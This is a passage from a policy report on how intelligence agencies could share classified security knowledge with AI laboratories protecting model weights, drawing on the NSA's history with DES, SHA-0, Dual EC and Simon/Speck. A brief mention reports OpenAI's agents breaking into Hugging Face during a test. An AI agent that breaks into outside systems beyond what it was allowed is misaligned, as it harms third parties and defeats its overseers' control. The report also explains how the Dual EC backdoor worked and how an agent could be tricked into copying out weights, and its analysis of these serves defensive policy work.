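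Other companies can still learn from the results. The 2024 guide tells banks to remove details such as system names and internet addresses from the reports they give to regulators, who then publish findings from many tests. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic* (2025) pools findings from banks, insurers and other financial firms, and includes the NCSC's view. The Bank has said these reviews particularly show the importance of good basic security. Even tests designed around capable attackers often find ordinary weaknesses, which supports the view that public good practice deserves most of the effort.

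### Turning an agency's analysis into public rules

An agency can also examine a whole industry using everything it knows, then help the government write public rules for it. Britain did this for telecommunications. In October 2018 the government began reviewing the industry's supply chain, with the NCSC's technical analysis "at the forefront" and contributions from telecoms companies, according to government evidence to the UK Parliament. The NCSC published a summary of its analysis in 2020 and drafted guidance on technical and procedural measures.

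That guidance became the basis for rules backed by law. The UK government's *Draft Revised Telecommunications Security Code of Practice*, a 2026 update, describes three layers. The law sets general duties, regulations from 2022 require specific security measures, and a code of practice gives large and medium-sized companies detailed guidelines. The code is the government's "preferred approach" to showing compliance, so a company can try to satisfy the law in another way. The code's technical content comes from the NCSC's draft guidance.

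Companies see both the rules and a published summary of the thinking behind them, which is the main difference from a control issued without a reason. For example, the NCSC told operators not to trust signalling, the messages that networks exchange to set up and route calls, according to a summary by Commsrisk, a telecoms risk website. The NCSC also recommended a secure national telecoms laboratory where researchers could test working copies of Britain's networks, with the security intended partly to keep any flaws they found confidential. Universities and small companies could then help find weaknesses without attackers reading about them before operators could respond.

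Rivals can read the rules and see which parts of a network worry the agency. But with dozens of measures for a whole industry, each with a plausible public reason, they and other outsiders would struggle to tell which one, if any, came from a secret. The telecoms code shows that an intelligence agency's analysis can end up in public rules, but not how much secret knowledge the code contains, since an engineer without a clearance might have written most of it.

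For AI data centres, the government could ask for a similar analysis and then require by law that no single component's failure can expose a leading model's weights. The leaking component would be one of many reasons for this rule, and the published analysis could give the others. Every laboratory the law covers would have to comply, including those without cleared staff, and a regulator could check their designs. A consensus committee could write the same general rule, but companies could not outvote or ignore a law.

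The British telecoms rules took about four years from the start of the review to the 2022 regulations, long enough for a state to steal many keys. Agencies can issue guidance faster because it doesn't have to go through the legislative process. The NCSC (2020) published advice on telecoms equipment from high-risk suppliers in January and updated it in July, after new American sanctions affected Huawei's ability to make chips with US technology. The NCSC could explain the change openly because the sanctions were public.

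### Using several channels for the same secret

The agency can use more than one channel for the leaking component. It could brief the leading laboratories now, have testers check whether a stolen key is enough to take the weights, and support a general legal rule that will protect everyone later. It could also tell the manufacturer once the flaw is no longer worth keeping secret. But each additional channel gives a rival another clue, and a briefing and a new product list in the same month would be easier to interpret than either alone.

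In the table, precision means how specifically a company learns what to change, and leak risk means the chance that a rival works out the secret. The ratings are rough judgements for a secret like the leaking component.

| Channel | Precision | Reach | Leak risk | Ease of audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitised release | Medium | Anyone who reads it | High when the method is secret; lower when only the source is | Medium: an auditor can check whether the company acted on it |
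| Public control without its reason | Low if the rule is broad | Every company that follows the document | Low if broad; higher if it singles out one product | High for the wording, low for the purpose |
| Public rule with a classified annex | High | Companies with cleared staff | Medium, and higher with every reader | Low without cleared auditors |
| Briefing for cleared staff | High | A few people | Low at first; higher once companies visibly act | Very low |
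| List of approved products | High for the choice of product, low for its use | Anyone allowed to buy | Medium to high, because rivals can compare products | High |
| Attack test guided by intelligence | Medium to high | One company at a time | Low if testers know only the starting point | Medium: the repairs are easy to check, the choice of attack is not |
| Agency analysis turned into public rules | Low to medium | Every company the law covers | Low | High |

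## Whether outsiders can trust requirements whose reasons are withheld

Most of these channels involve following an instruction without knowing the full reason for it. Cryptographers have been in that position since the 1970s, because the NSA helps write open encryption standards and often keeps its reasons secret. Four of its interventions are well documented, and they turned out very differently.

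### DES: stronger tables and a shorter key

In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM for a way to encrypt messages from its cash machines. The cipher that IBM's team designed, with technical advice from the NSA, became the US government's Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977. The government published exactly how the cipher worked, but not why IBM had built it that way.

The suspicious part was a set of eight lookup tables, called S-boxes, each of which turns six bits into four. The rest of the cipher only shuffles and adds bits, so if the tables were badly chosen, an attacker could solve it like a set of simple equations. Outsiders did not know how IBM had chosen the numbers in the tables, and many guessed that the tables contained a trapdoor, a weakness that only those who knew about it could use.

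Coppersmith, one of the designers, explained the tables in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994). By 1974 the team knew of an attack now called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker gets the target to encrypt pairs of messages that differ in a way he has chosen, then tracks how the difference changes through the cipher. Both messages are mixed with the same secret key, so the key cancels out when he compares them. If a table turns one input difference into the same output difference unusually often, he can predict the difference through the cipher's 16 rounds and work back to the key. IBM chose tables in which, for any given input difference, no output difference came up for more than eight of the 32 possible pairs. To break DES this way, an attacker would have to get the target to encrypt more than a thousand terabytes of text.

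After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept the design rules for DES secret. Publishing them would have revealed an attack that works against many ciphers, and the United States would have lost its lead over other countries. Academic researchers published the attack in 1990, about 16 years after IBM knew of it. Coppersmith, who helped design DES at IBM, admits to strong opinions about it, but outsiders could test the cipher's tables for themselves. According to an encyclopedia article in SolarSPELL, a digital library, the tables resisted the attack much better than random ones would have.

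The same article reports that the NSA tried to persuade IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and that they settled on 56. Each lost bit halves the number of possible keys, so the compromise made it 256 times easier to break the cipher by trying every key. An expert on a 2014 review panel knew of no technical justification for the cut, since the shorter key did not make the cipher any faster. The NSA supported protection against an attack that almost nobody knew about, but weakened DES against the most obvious one, which the agency was presumably better equipped to carry out than anyone else. Outsiders had been wrong about the tables, but they had good reason to complain about the key and needed no secret knowledge to do so.

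### SHA-0: a correction without an explanation

In 1993 NIST published the Secure Hash Algorithm, an NSA design for computing hashes, or file fingerprints. The government soon withdrew this version, now known as SHA-0, and in 1995 NIST issued a replacement, now known as SHA-1. The NSA said the change corrected a flaw that made the original less secure, but did not identify the flaw.

The NSA's change from SHA-0 to SHA-1 only added a one-bit rotation to one step of the calculation. Cryptographers could not rule out that the NSA was making the algorithm worse, but they could compare the two versions and look for what the rotation prevented. In 1998 the French researchers Florent Chabaud and Antoine Joux published an attack that finds two files with the same SHA-0 fingerprint in about 2^61 steps. Finding such a pair for a sound algorithm of that size should take about 2^80 steps, roughly half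 a million times more. Their attack did not work on SHA-1, so the NSA's change had fixed a real weakness.

Anyone who trusted the NSA in 1995 was right three years before the public evidence appeared. But rival services could compare the two versions as easily as the French researchers did, so the correction also gave them a clue to the flaw. Academic researchers later found a weakness in SHA-1, the new version the NSA had approved, in 2005 and produced two different files with the same fingerprint in 2017. The NSA may have missed that weakness, or known about it and kept silent.

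### Dual_EC_DRBG: a constant with a private key

Encryption software uses random numbers to make keys, and an attacker who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. Dual_EC_DRBG, usually called Dual EC, is a method for producing such numbers. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) traces how the method became a standard and explains how whoever chose its constants could predict its output.

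The method uses two published constants, P and Q, which are points on a mathematical curve. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but nobody has published a practical way to recover the number from the result. The generator keeps a secret number, s. At each step it multiplies Q by s and releases most of the result as its random output. It also multiplies P by s to get the next secret number.

Suppose the person who chose the constants first picked a private number, d, and then made P equal to d times Q. He sees an output, which is essentially sQ, and multiplies it by d:

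d × sQ = s × dQ = sP

Someone who knows d, the number that relates the two points, can calculate the generator's next secret number and, from that, everything it produces afterwards. The generator holds back 16 bits of each output, but he can find them by trying at most 65,536 possibilities. The two points look ordinary to anyone who does not know d.

Researchers outside the NSA do not know d, so they tested the attack by putting their own constants into real software. A small group of computers recovered the secret number in under three seconds with one version of an RSA Security product. With Microsoft's software, the recovery took one to three hours.

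The people writing the standard had several warnings. In October 2004 John Kelsey of NIST asked where Q, one of the method's two points, came from. Don Johnson, who had presented the method at a NIST workshop, replied that Q could have been generated by an open procedure, but that the NSA had "kyboshed this idea" and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. The NSA told the committee that it had generated both points "in a secure, classified way". It wanted devices that already used them to qualify for government certification, and thought it reasonable to let other users generate their own. NIST added instructions for generating new points, but kept a rule that only products using the NSA's points could be certified.

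In March 2006 a Norwegian mathematician, Kristian Gjøsteen, showed that Dual EC's output was not properly random. Releasing fewer bits at each step would have fixed this and closed the back door. The NSA said the fix was unnecessary, and NIST published the standard that June without it. ISO had already adopted Dual EC in 2005. Nineteen of the 24 voting countries had approved ISO's own draft on random numbers, but the United States objected to the whole document and supplied a 153-page alternative that contained Dual EC.

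Two Microsoft researchers described the possible back door in Dual EC at a public conference in 2007. NIST told critics it had no evidence that anyone knew the secret numbers, and it did not change the standard. In September 2013, newspapers reported that the NSA had engineered the weakness, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. Within days NIST advised against using Dual EC, and it later removed the algorithm from the standard. Reuters also reported that the NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million to make Dual EC the default in one of its products.

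The expert on the 2014 panel thought it "highly likely" that the NSA had created a trapdoor, and that NIST had believed in good faith that there was none. Such a design also puts its owner's own country at risk. In 2015 Juniper, an American maker of network equipment, found unauthorised code in its firewalls, which used a version of Dual EC. Researchers discovered that an intruder had replaced the constant Q.

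### Simon and Speck: delegates who refused

In 2013 the NSA published two ciphers, Simon and Speck, for devices with little computing power. It later proposed them for an ISO standard, and two of their designers became editors of the text. The NSA had not published the usual case for the ciphers' security, and several delegates asked for it. They particularly wanted to know how the agency had chosen the number of times each cipher repeats its scrambling step, since too few repetitions leave little protection against future attacks.

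According to delegates who opposed the ciphers, an NSA expert called Dual EC the elephant in the room during the discussions, said the agency had apologised and suggested moving on. In early 2017 the national bodies voted 15 to 8 in favour, just short of two-thirds, with 26 abstentions. The NSA then released a design document, but its security section relied mostly on analysis that outsiders had already published. A second vote, 15 to 7, reached two-thirds, but the objections continued.

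At a meeting in Berlin that October, delegates asked the NSA's editors whether the agency had known in 2013 about all the attacks that academics later published, and whether it knew of any others. The editors refused to answer. In the next ballot, support fell to 14 votes in favor and 8 against. In April 2018, the 16 countries represented at a meeting in Wuhan voted 8 to 4 to cancel the project, with four abstentions.

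The delegates had not found a back door in Simon or Speck, and the working group said its decision was not a judgement on the ciphers' security. The delegates may have rejected two good ciphers. Neal Ziring, a senior NSA official, defended both as sound, citing several years of analysis inside the agency as well as the academic work. NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update* notes that another part of ISO accepted them for radio-frequency tags seven months after the decision.

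The two questions in Berlin were hard for an intelligence agency to answer. Even a plain "no" would reveal something to rivals about the limits of its knowledge, and after a few such answers a refusal would look like a "yes". But the delegates could not simply trust the NSA the way NIST had over Dual EC. As a reader commented on LWN (2025), a technology news site, the agency's helpful change to DES and its harmful constants in Dual EC looked the same from outside.

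### NIST's reforms after 2013

NIST began reviewing its procedures in November 2013 and brought in seven outside experts, including the cryptographers Ron Rivest and Bart Preneel. *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), a report by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, recommended more openness, public competitions to choose algorithms, and more technical staff. NIST had relied on the NSA while writing the Dual EC standard because it employed nobody with expertise in the mathematics involved.

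The committee asked that NIST be able to assess the NSA's advice and reject it "when warranted". It still wanted NIST to consult the agency, as the law requires, and the DES tables show what might have been lost without that advice. One panel member also examined the agreement between the two organisations. Under the 1989 version, a joint working group reviewed new security techniques before the public could see them. If the two sides disagreed, either could take the dispute to cabinet secretaries and eventually the president. NIST could take no action until the dispute was resolved, which could have given the NSA an effective veto. A 2010 revision dropped the passage on disputes but kept the review before publication.

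NIST released its records on Dual EC and the agreement with the NSA. After two rounds of public comment, NIST completed new written procedures in March 2016. These reforms make it harder for the NSA to introduce something without NIST's staff noticing, but they do not require the NSA to give its reasons.

NIST's central mistake, as a member of its staff described it to the panel, was to ask whether it thought there was a trapdoor, when it should have asked whether to include an algorithm that could have one. NIST could have answered the second question by looking at the design, without having to judge the NSA's honesty as the first required. It could also have removed the danger without accusing anybody, by generating new values for P and Q at random in a public ceremony.

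### The dispute over post-quantum encryption

A large enough quantum computer could break much of today's encryption, so governments and companies are moving to "post-quantum" methods. NIST chose ML-KEM, the main post-quantum method for agreeing on keys, through a public competition and standardized it in August 2024. Engineers can use it alone or combine it with an older method in a hybrid. As LWN explains, a properly built hybrid stays secure as long as either of its two parts does.

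In 2025 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical rules, was working on both versions for TLS, the protocol that protects connections to websites. Daniel Bernstein, one of the researchers who traced the history of Dual EC, objected to the version without the older method. On the cr.yp.to blog (2025), he described the dispute as a choice between double and single encryption and accused the NSA and GCHQ of pushing for the weaker option. He also claimed in *NSA and IETF, part 4* (2025) that IETF managers censored one of his objections. The working group asked for objections again in February 2026, and Bernstein complained on the cr.yp.to blog (2026) that critics have to keep explaining themselves in detail while supporters can give cursory reasons or none.

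Much of Bernstein's case concerns money. An NSA official wrote in June 2024 that the agency did not expect to support hybrids in national security systems, and a Cisco employee later explained that the company would build the non-hybrid version because an important customer would buy nothing else. An agency backed by a large military budget can shape what manufacturers sell without persuading a standards committee.

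Other engineers think Bernstein exaggerates. In *NSA up to their old tricks*, an exchange on a cryptography mailing list, Salz (2025) replied that the IETF was not weakening anything, since the hybrid was already in wide use on the web and nobody had taken up the non-hybrid draft. Williams (2025) pointed out there that Bernstein claims only that ML-KEM might be weak, not that it is weak or has a back door. This suspicion is much milder than the one about Dual EC, and the hybrid addresses it because users who combine both methods do not have to decide whether the NSA is honest.

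On 2 December 2026, two days after Anthropic published its theoretical attack on lattices, the mathematics behind ML-KEM, the NSA urged national security systems to move to post-quantum encryption faster. InfoCom's *Η NSA ζητεί άμεση επιτάχυνση της μετάβασης στη μετακβαντική κρυπτογραφία* (2026) reports that the agency cited findings from AI companies without identifying the systems they affected, so outsiders had to guess at its reasons. An investor quoted in The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026) thought that an AI laboratory might have found a faster way to break older encryption with ordinary computers, or that the agency was worried about the lattice result. The first would be a reason to adopt ML-KEM quickly, but the second would be a reason to be careful with it. Coin-Turk's *Adam Back, NSA'in kuantum sonrası şifreleme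 çağrısını sorguladı* reports that Adam Back, a Bitcoin veteran, asked why doubts about the new algorithms should lead people to adopt them sooner.

The independent cryptographers who reviewed Anthropic's work gave their reasons. The attack would need a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe contains, according to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), and the reviewers encouraged hybrids built on different kinds of mathematics. The NSA's advisory the same week also pointed organisations to hybrid methods for TLS, according to iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration*. The public advice on hybrids had become easier to trust, because users could act on it whichever guess about the NSA's motives was right. Two members of Congress had asked for a classified briefing, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic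 Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. A briefing might reassure them but would not help anyone else check the NSA's claims.

### The conflict of interest and the agencies' reply

The NSA has a conflict of interest because its targets buy the same products as the people it advises, and this would be true even if nobody there were unusually dishonest. The conflict became more than a theoretical worry after the leaks. One of the leaked documents quoted in the 2014 review lists aims that include inserting vulnerabilities into commercial encryption and influencing standards.

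The agencies' best reply is that they rely on the same systems themselves, which is stronger evidence than any assurance in a press release. The NSA requires ML-KEM and its companion for digital signatures, ML-DSA, at every level of classification. If it knew of a weakness in either, it would be putting American secrets at risk, because Russia or China might find it too.

But the NSA could also have defended Dual EC by saying that it used the method itself. Richard George, a former technical director of the agency's defensive side, said in 2014 that it had wanted the method in the standard because it planned to use it. That could be true even if Dual EC had a back door, because whoever holds the private key, d, can use the method fairly safely unless a rival steals the key. An agency's own use of a product is therefore good evidence against flaws that any clever attacker could find, but poor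 evidence against flaws that only the holder of a private key can exploit. It is also weaker evidence if the agency adds protections that ordinary buyers lack, or uses a different version. Buyers should ask whether the agency uses the same product, with the same settings, to protect important secrets.

### From ciphers to rules for AI laboratories

It would be hard to hide a deliberate weakness in an instruction like "require two people to approve access to the model weights". An engineer can picture what it does in the laboratory and see that the worst likely result is wasted time. Most of the rules in the agencies' guidance on AI are of this kind. Requirements that specify a number or a product leave more room for a hidden weakness.

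| Requirement | How a dishonest author could exploit it | What outsiders can check without the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Two people approve access to the weights | Leave one kind of access off the list | Which kinds of access the list covers |
| A limit on outgoing data | Set the limit too high | How long a thief would need at that speed |
| Shielding against stray signals | Choose a level that the agency's own receivers can beat | How well the shielding works, but not how good the best receivers are |
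| A named security product | Name one that the agency can enter | Parts of the design, but rarely all the built-in software |
| A constant in a cipher | Choose it to match a private key | Whether its author generated it openly |

The main risk in the plainer rules is omission. An agency that enters foreign data centres through server firmware could publish a long and sensible list that never mentions firmware. Outsiders would find nothing wrong with any item, and a laboratory that had worked through the list might stop looking for other dangers. A missing item is harder to notice than the short key in DES, which critics could see. Outsiders can compare the agency's list with independent ones, such as RAND's list of 38 ways to reach a model's weights, but this will not reveal a method missing from both.

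Products are closer to the Dual EC case. Dual EC was so slow that few people would have chosen it on its merits, and it spread with the help of a certification rule and a payment to a supplier. An agency could promote a security chip or an encryptor in the same ways, and a laboratory would struggle to find a back door in the chip. In the earlier example of the flawed data-centre component, the NSA could reduce suspicion by telling laboratories what to avoid and letting them choose the replacement. To steer them to a product it can enter, it would then have to rule out nearly every alternative, which people would notice. But this approach sacrifices some secrecy, since naming the product to avoid gives rivals a better clue about the flaw than naming one to buy.

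Laboratories can also use the hybrid approach, as the SL5 draft does with its two encryptors from different makers. If an agency recommends an encryptor, a laboratory can run it in series with one it chose independently, using separate keys. In general, a measure added to existing protections requires less trust than one that replaces them, provided it does not get privileged access to the weights. Even if there were good reasons for it, a monitoring program that can read every server's memory would not meet that condition.

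How much trust a laboratory needs also depends on where it is. The NSA has a strong interest in keeping Chinese spies away from an American laboratory's weights, and little obvious reason to leave them a way in. But it may want access to foreign data centres that use the same equipment, so a French or Korean laboratory, or a national delegate to ISO, has more reason to ask what an unexplained American requirement is for. Such a requirement may therefore be acceptable in an agreement between the NSA and a few American companies but a poor candidate for an international standard.

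## Who can apply and check classified requirements at AI companies

A classified security requirement protects an AI laboratory only if someone can impose it, people at the laboratory are allowed to read it, and an inspector can tell whether they have followed it. Congress and President Trump have given the NSA new work on advanced AI since December 2025, but neither has given it the power to tell a private laboratory how to protect its model weights.

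### What Congress asked the NSA to write

The defence authorisation act for 2026 became law on 18 December 2025. One provision, U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025), also makes the NSA's AI Security Center responsible for writing guidance to defend AI from theft by "nation-state adversaries". The NSA's director must identify weaknesses that a state could use for theft or sabotage, the parts of the supply chain and development process that would most help a rival, and ways to prevent, detect and recover from attacks. The director may work with companies and researchers who volunteer, and may lend them computing power.

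The provision grew out of the "AI Security Playbook" bill, which came before the U.S. Congress in June 2025, and a Senate companion, the *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025* (2025). Both bills would have required more than the provision does.

| | House bill | Senate bill | Section 6601 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | States and other well-resourced thieves | States and other well-resourced thieves or saboteurs | States only |
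| Unclassified advice | Required, in general terms | Required, in detail | Optional |
| Classified material | Optional annex | Optional annex, plus required material for briefing companies | Optional |
| Consulting AI developers | Required | Required | Optional |
| Reports to Congress | After 90 and 270 days | After 180 and 365 days | None |
| Study of a government-run AI project | Required | None | None |

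Under the final text, the director chooses who receives the guidance and whether to classify it. He could comply by sending a classified document to three companies, or by publishing general advice that rival states can read. Both bills would have required him to give Congress a report with a public version. The Senate bill also listed subjects to cover, including procedures for protecting model weights, staff vetting and counterintelligence, but Congress left that list out of the law.

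The House sponsors had wanted the NSA to identify which levels of security would require substantial government involvement in building advanced AI, and to describe what a project in a "highly secure governmental environment" would look like. They specified that this part of the bill did not authorise any regulation. They also exempted the NSA's consultations with developers from the law on federal advisory committees, which normally opens such meetings to the public.

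It is unclear whether the NSA has finished the guidance. The law sets no deadline, and if the guidance went only to selected companies, there might be no public record of it. The agency's public documents on AI from autumn 2026 cover the related problems of distillation and incidents involving AI agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the October practices on agents define a "control incident" as something an agent did without instruction from its operator or "any adversarial source". If a foreign intelligence service tricked a laboratory's agent into copying out the weights, the breach would be serious but would fall outside this definition.

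### A bill that would share secrets without setting rules

The U.S. Senate Intelligence Committee passed its intelligence bill for fiscal year 2027 by 14 votes to 3, according to Senator Warner's office (*Senate Intelligence Committee Passes the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). The bill would give the AI Security Center 180 days to start a three-year pilot programme to share intelligence with AI companies about foreign attempts to steal, copy or sabotage their systems. The center could remove sensitive details, divide a report so that part of it can circulate more widely, or write a classified annex for employees with clearances.

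The programme "shall not establish standards, requirements, or best practices" for developing or deploying AI, and taking part would not count as government certification. In the example of the flawed data-centre component, the NSA could use the programme to warn a laboratory that the component leaks keys, but not to require a replacement. The bill provides for audits, but they would cover how companies store and pass on the intelligence, not whether they act on it.

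Participants would also have to supply AI or related infrastructure to an intelligence agency or the defence department. A laboratory that turned down such work would be ineligible, even if a foreign state wanted its model weights. The definition also requires a participant to be a "United States citizen", a term that normally describes a person rather than a company. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) makes clear that the programme is meant for frontier AI developers, so lawmakers may need to clarify the wording.

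The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret for its own operations. Another section of the bill would have the NSA's director examine and report to Congress on whether this process is good enough at identifying flaws in AI. That could lead to more disclosure, although the NSA has a strong interest of its own in the process.

None of this was law by mid-November 2026. The House committee had passed its own version in July, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026). The intelligence act for 2026 passed as a division of U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the prospects of the 2027 defence act as uncertain after the elections. If the new intelligence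 bill is also attached to the defence act, a dispute over military spending could delay it.

### Standards for high-security data centres

The Trump administration's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) came closer to proposing requirements. It called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centres, to be developed under the joint leadership of defence and intelligence bodies and NIST. People who know how states break into systems would therefore work with people who write public security catalogues. They could publish most of the text and restrict the most revealing details to readers with clearances.

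The plan proposed these standards for data centres that serve the military and intelligence agencies, which can write a standard into a contract and inspect the building. A laboratory that trains its models elsewhere would not have to follow the standard there. The weights it keeps at that site may be the same ones it later installs in the secure building, so a thief would prefer to steal the less protected copy.

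The plan set no date for the standards, and it is unclear how far the work has got. NIST has reported progress on a different recommendation. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* says NIST presented the October practices as a step towards including AI in the government's existing incident-handling procedures. The SL5 draft, which has no official force, is currently the only detailed public design for a data centre that can withstand attacks by a state.

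### What the June 2026 order tests

On 2 June 2026 Trump gave the NSA a role in assessing new models. The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* told the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop, within 60 days, a classified way of measuring how good AI models are at hacking and other cyber tasks. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. In *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the law firm Ropes & Gray considered it notable that an intelligence agency would make this decision instead of a civilian body such as NIST.

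Developers can ask whether a model they are working on qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and help choose those partners. All of this is voluntary, and the order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing or advance approval of new models.

These tests measure what a model can do, not how well its developer protects it. The NSA's director would reach the same decision about whether a very capable model was covered even if the laboratory kept it on a badly guarded server. The order attaches conditions on cyber-security and disloyal insiders to the government's access, but these protect the model while officials are using it. The review may also come late. A thief can take the weights as soon as training has produced them, but in August officials encouraged companies to submit models as close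 to public release as possible, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

The designation could still help with protection later, because it gives officials a list of models that would be dangerous in the wrong hands. Congress or a government customer could require stronger security for every model on it. But a list based on hacking ability would miss models that are valuable for other reasons. The House playbook bill used a broader test, which included expert-level ability in biology, chemistry, persuasion and AI research.

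### A framework that companies could not copy

The order classified the testing process, but officials chose to keep the framework for taking part secret too, which the order did not require. The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was complete but would not reveal its contents or who had seen it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, officials went through it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). The companies had seen a draft and sent back changes, but could not scan or photograph the final document, according to a September *Scoop* from Axios (2026), so they were largely working from memory.

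Memory is a poor basis for complying with classified requirements. Two companies may remember the same rule differently, and neither can check its version. An auditor would have nothing to compare their conduct with.

Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reports that some in the industry feared companies outside the meeting would stay out of the programme because they did not know what they would be joining. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the programme a "de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's approach. The Center for Democracy and Technology wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework. Tim Harper, who works at the center, argued that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law.

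Outsiders also cannot find out how the reviews turn out. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or reveal who took part. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, volunteered that his company had submitted its Astra model and called the process productive. Customers of a company that kept quiet would not know whether its model had been reviewed. Axios also found that the framework had no procedure for publicly reporting incidents that models cause before release, such as the July break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents during a test.

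The White House did not answer Semafor's question about its reasons. The Semafor columnist who partly defended the secrecy also thought critics were wrong to imagine officials were hiding a reliable safety test, because nobody has one yet.

His case for keeping early knowledge of hacking abilities private applies better to the tests than to the whole framework. If the test questions leaked, developers could train their models on them, and foreign services would learn which hacking abilities worry American officials most. Publishing how to apply, how long a review lasts or how a company can dispute the result creates neither danger. But Conner (2026) reports in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still unpublished in October. A classified security requirement could likewise have public rules on whom it covers, who inspects and how to appeal, while its technical details stay secret.

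### Clearing people at an AI laboratory

Suppose a laboratory accepts a classified annex that names the flawed component. Thirty engineers maintain the systems that hold its model weights, and 12 of them are not US citizens. The United States normally gives clearances only to citizens, so at most 18 could read the annex. If eight of those 18 obtain clearances, they can use the annex to write ordinary work orders for everyone else, such as an instruction to replace one part with another.

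That works for a simple replacement but works badly if the laboratory has to redesign how it stores keys, because an engineer who does not know how the old component leaked them may repeat the mistake. The person who understands the storage software best may be one of the 12 who cannot attend classified discussions. The laboratory could move those 12 to other work, but it would lose their skill and their ability to spot errors. The problem is smaller at a laboratory that already gives very few people access to the weights, because fewer people need clearances.

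A laboratory that wants to keep the annex on its premises normally needs a company clearance as well. Officials then look at who owns and controls the company, which could cause problems for a laboratory with large foreign investors.

The Senate Intelligence Committee has proposed faster clearance decisions for leading AI companies and researchers, or "one-time read-ins", in which officials share a particular secret with someone on a single occasion. The committee had repeatedly heard that the government was not doing enough to warn AI companies about foreign espionage. It therefore directed the FBI and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, which coordinates American work against foreign spies, to develop a plan for briefing these companies, as well as academic and non-profit researchers.

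A one-time read-in would suit a warning about one component but would work less well for continuing supervision, because the person who heard the secret could not consult the file a year later to see whether a new product had the same flaw. The wait for a full clearance is also hard to predict. The committee noted that waiting times for new staff had improved, but it shared the concern of Congress's auditors, who reported in December 2025 that the government's data on clearances had significant reliability problems.

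### Auditing against a secret text

An inspector who checks a laboratory against the annex needs a clearance and a good understanding of AI infrastructure, and should be independent of both the laboratory and the agency that wrote the annex. Few people meet all these requirements. NSA staff could read and understand the annex, but they would be judging the effects of their own advice. They would also learn where the laboratory's defences were weak, which foreign customers might not like. Private auditors could be more independent, but the government would decide which of them received clearances.

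One solution is to divide the work so that most of it needs no clearance. A cleared inspector reads the annex and uses it to list the equipment that the laboratory may use near its keys. An auditor without clearance then checks every device in the racks against the list. The inspector confirms that the list covers everything in the annex, and tells the board only whether the laboratory has passed. But if the inspector has misread the annex, the auditor will check for the wrong things, and nobody on the board will be able to tell.

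The big laboratories will soon have more outside auditors. Six companies signed a White House accord in September 2026 that commits them to internal controls, an internal team to oversee those controls and an external audit, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). In December they agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the month and to aim for an independent board committee's first review by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

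These auditors will monitor model safety, including whether models get into computer systems in unexpected ways. Checking whether a foreign service could steal the weights is a different job, though some auditors could do both if they had clearances. The auditors will also be new targets for spies. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, called in December for independent evaluators to have access to developers' internal systems, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Anyone with that access should go through at least the same background checks as the laboratory's own staff.

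### What a company can tell investors, customers and courts

Secret requirements are harder to manage at a company with public shareholders. SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed it had confidentially filed for a stock-market listing on the day Trump signed the June order. The company had gone public by December, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

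American securities rules keep classified information out of public filings, but they also forbid companies from misleading investors. Suppose a listed laboratory learns about the flawed component and spends $200 million replacing it. It can report the expense and warn in general terms that states may try to steal its models, but it cannot disclose that a flawed component had been protecting the model weights, its most valuable asset. If it has previously called its protection of the weights excellent, its lawyers will have to correct that impression without revealing why.

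The laboratory would also have little to show its customers. Under the Senate bill, it could not present its participation in the pilot programme as a government endorsement. Without the NSA's permission, it also could not share the intelligence with anyone except other participants and intelligence agencies. Read literally, that rules out telling a customer, an insurer or even the component's manufacturer, which may be the only one able to fix it. The NSA would need to give permission quickly for the warning to be of much use.

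If someone stole the weights anyway, shareholders might sue the laboratory for carelessness, and its best defence might be that it had followed the classified annex. The government can ask a judge to exclude such evidence as a state secret. In a dispute over a cancelled stealth aircraft, the manufacturers argued that the government had withheld what it knew about stealth technology. The courts could not examine that argument without exposing secrets, so in 2011 the Supreme Court left both sides where they had been before the lawsuit. A laboratory could lose a good defence in the same way, or its shareholders could lose a good claim.

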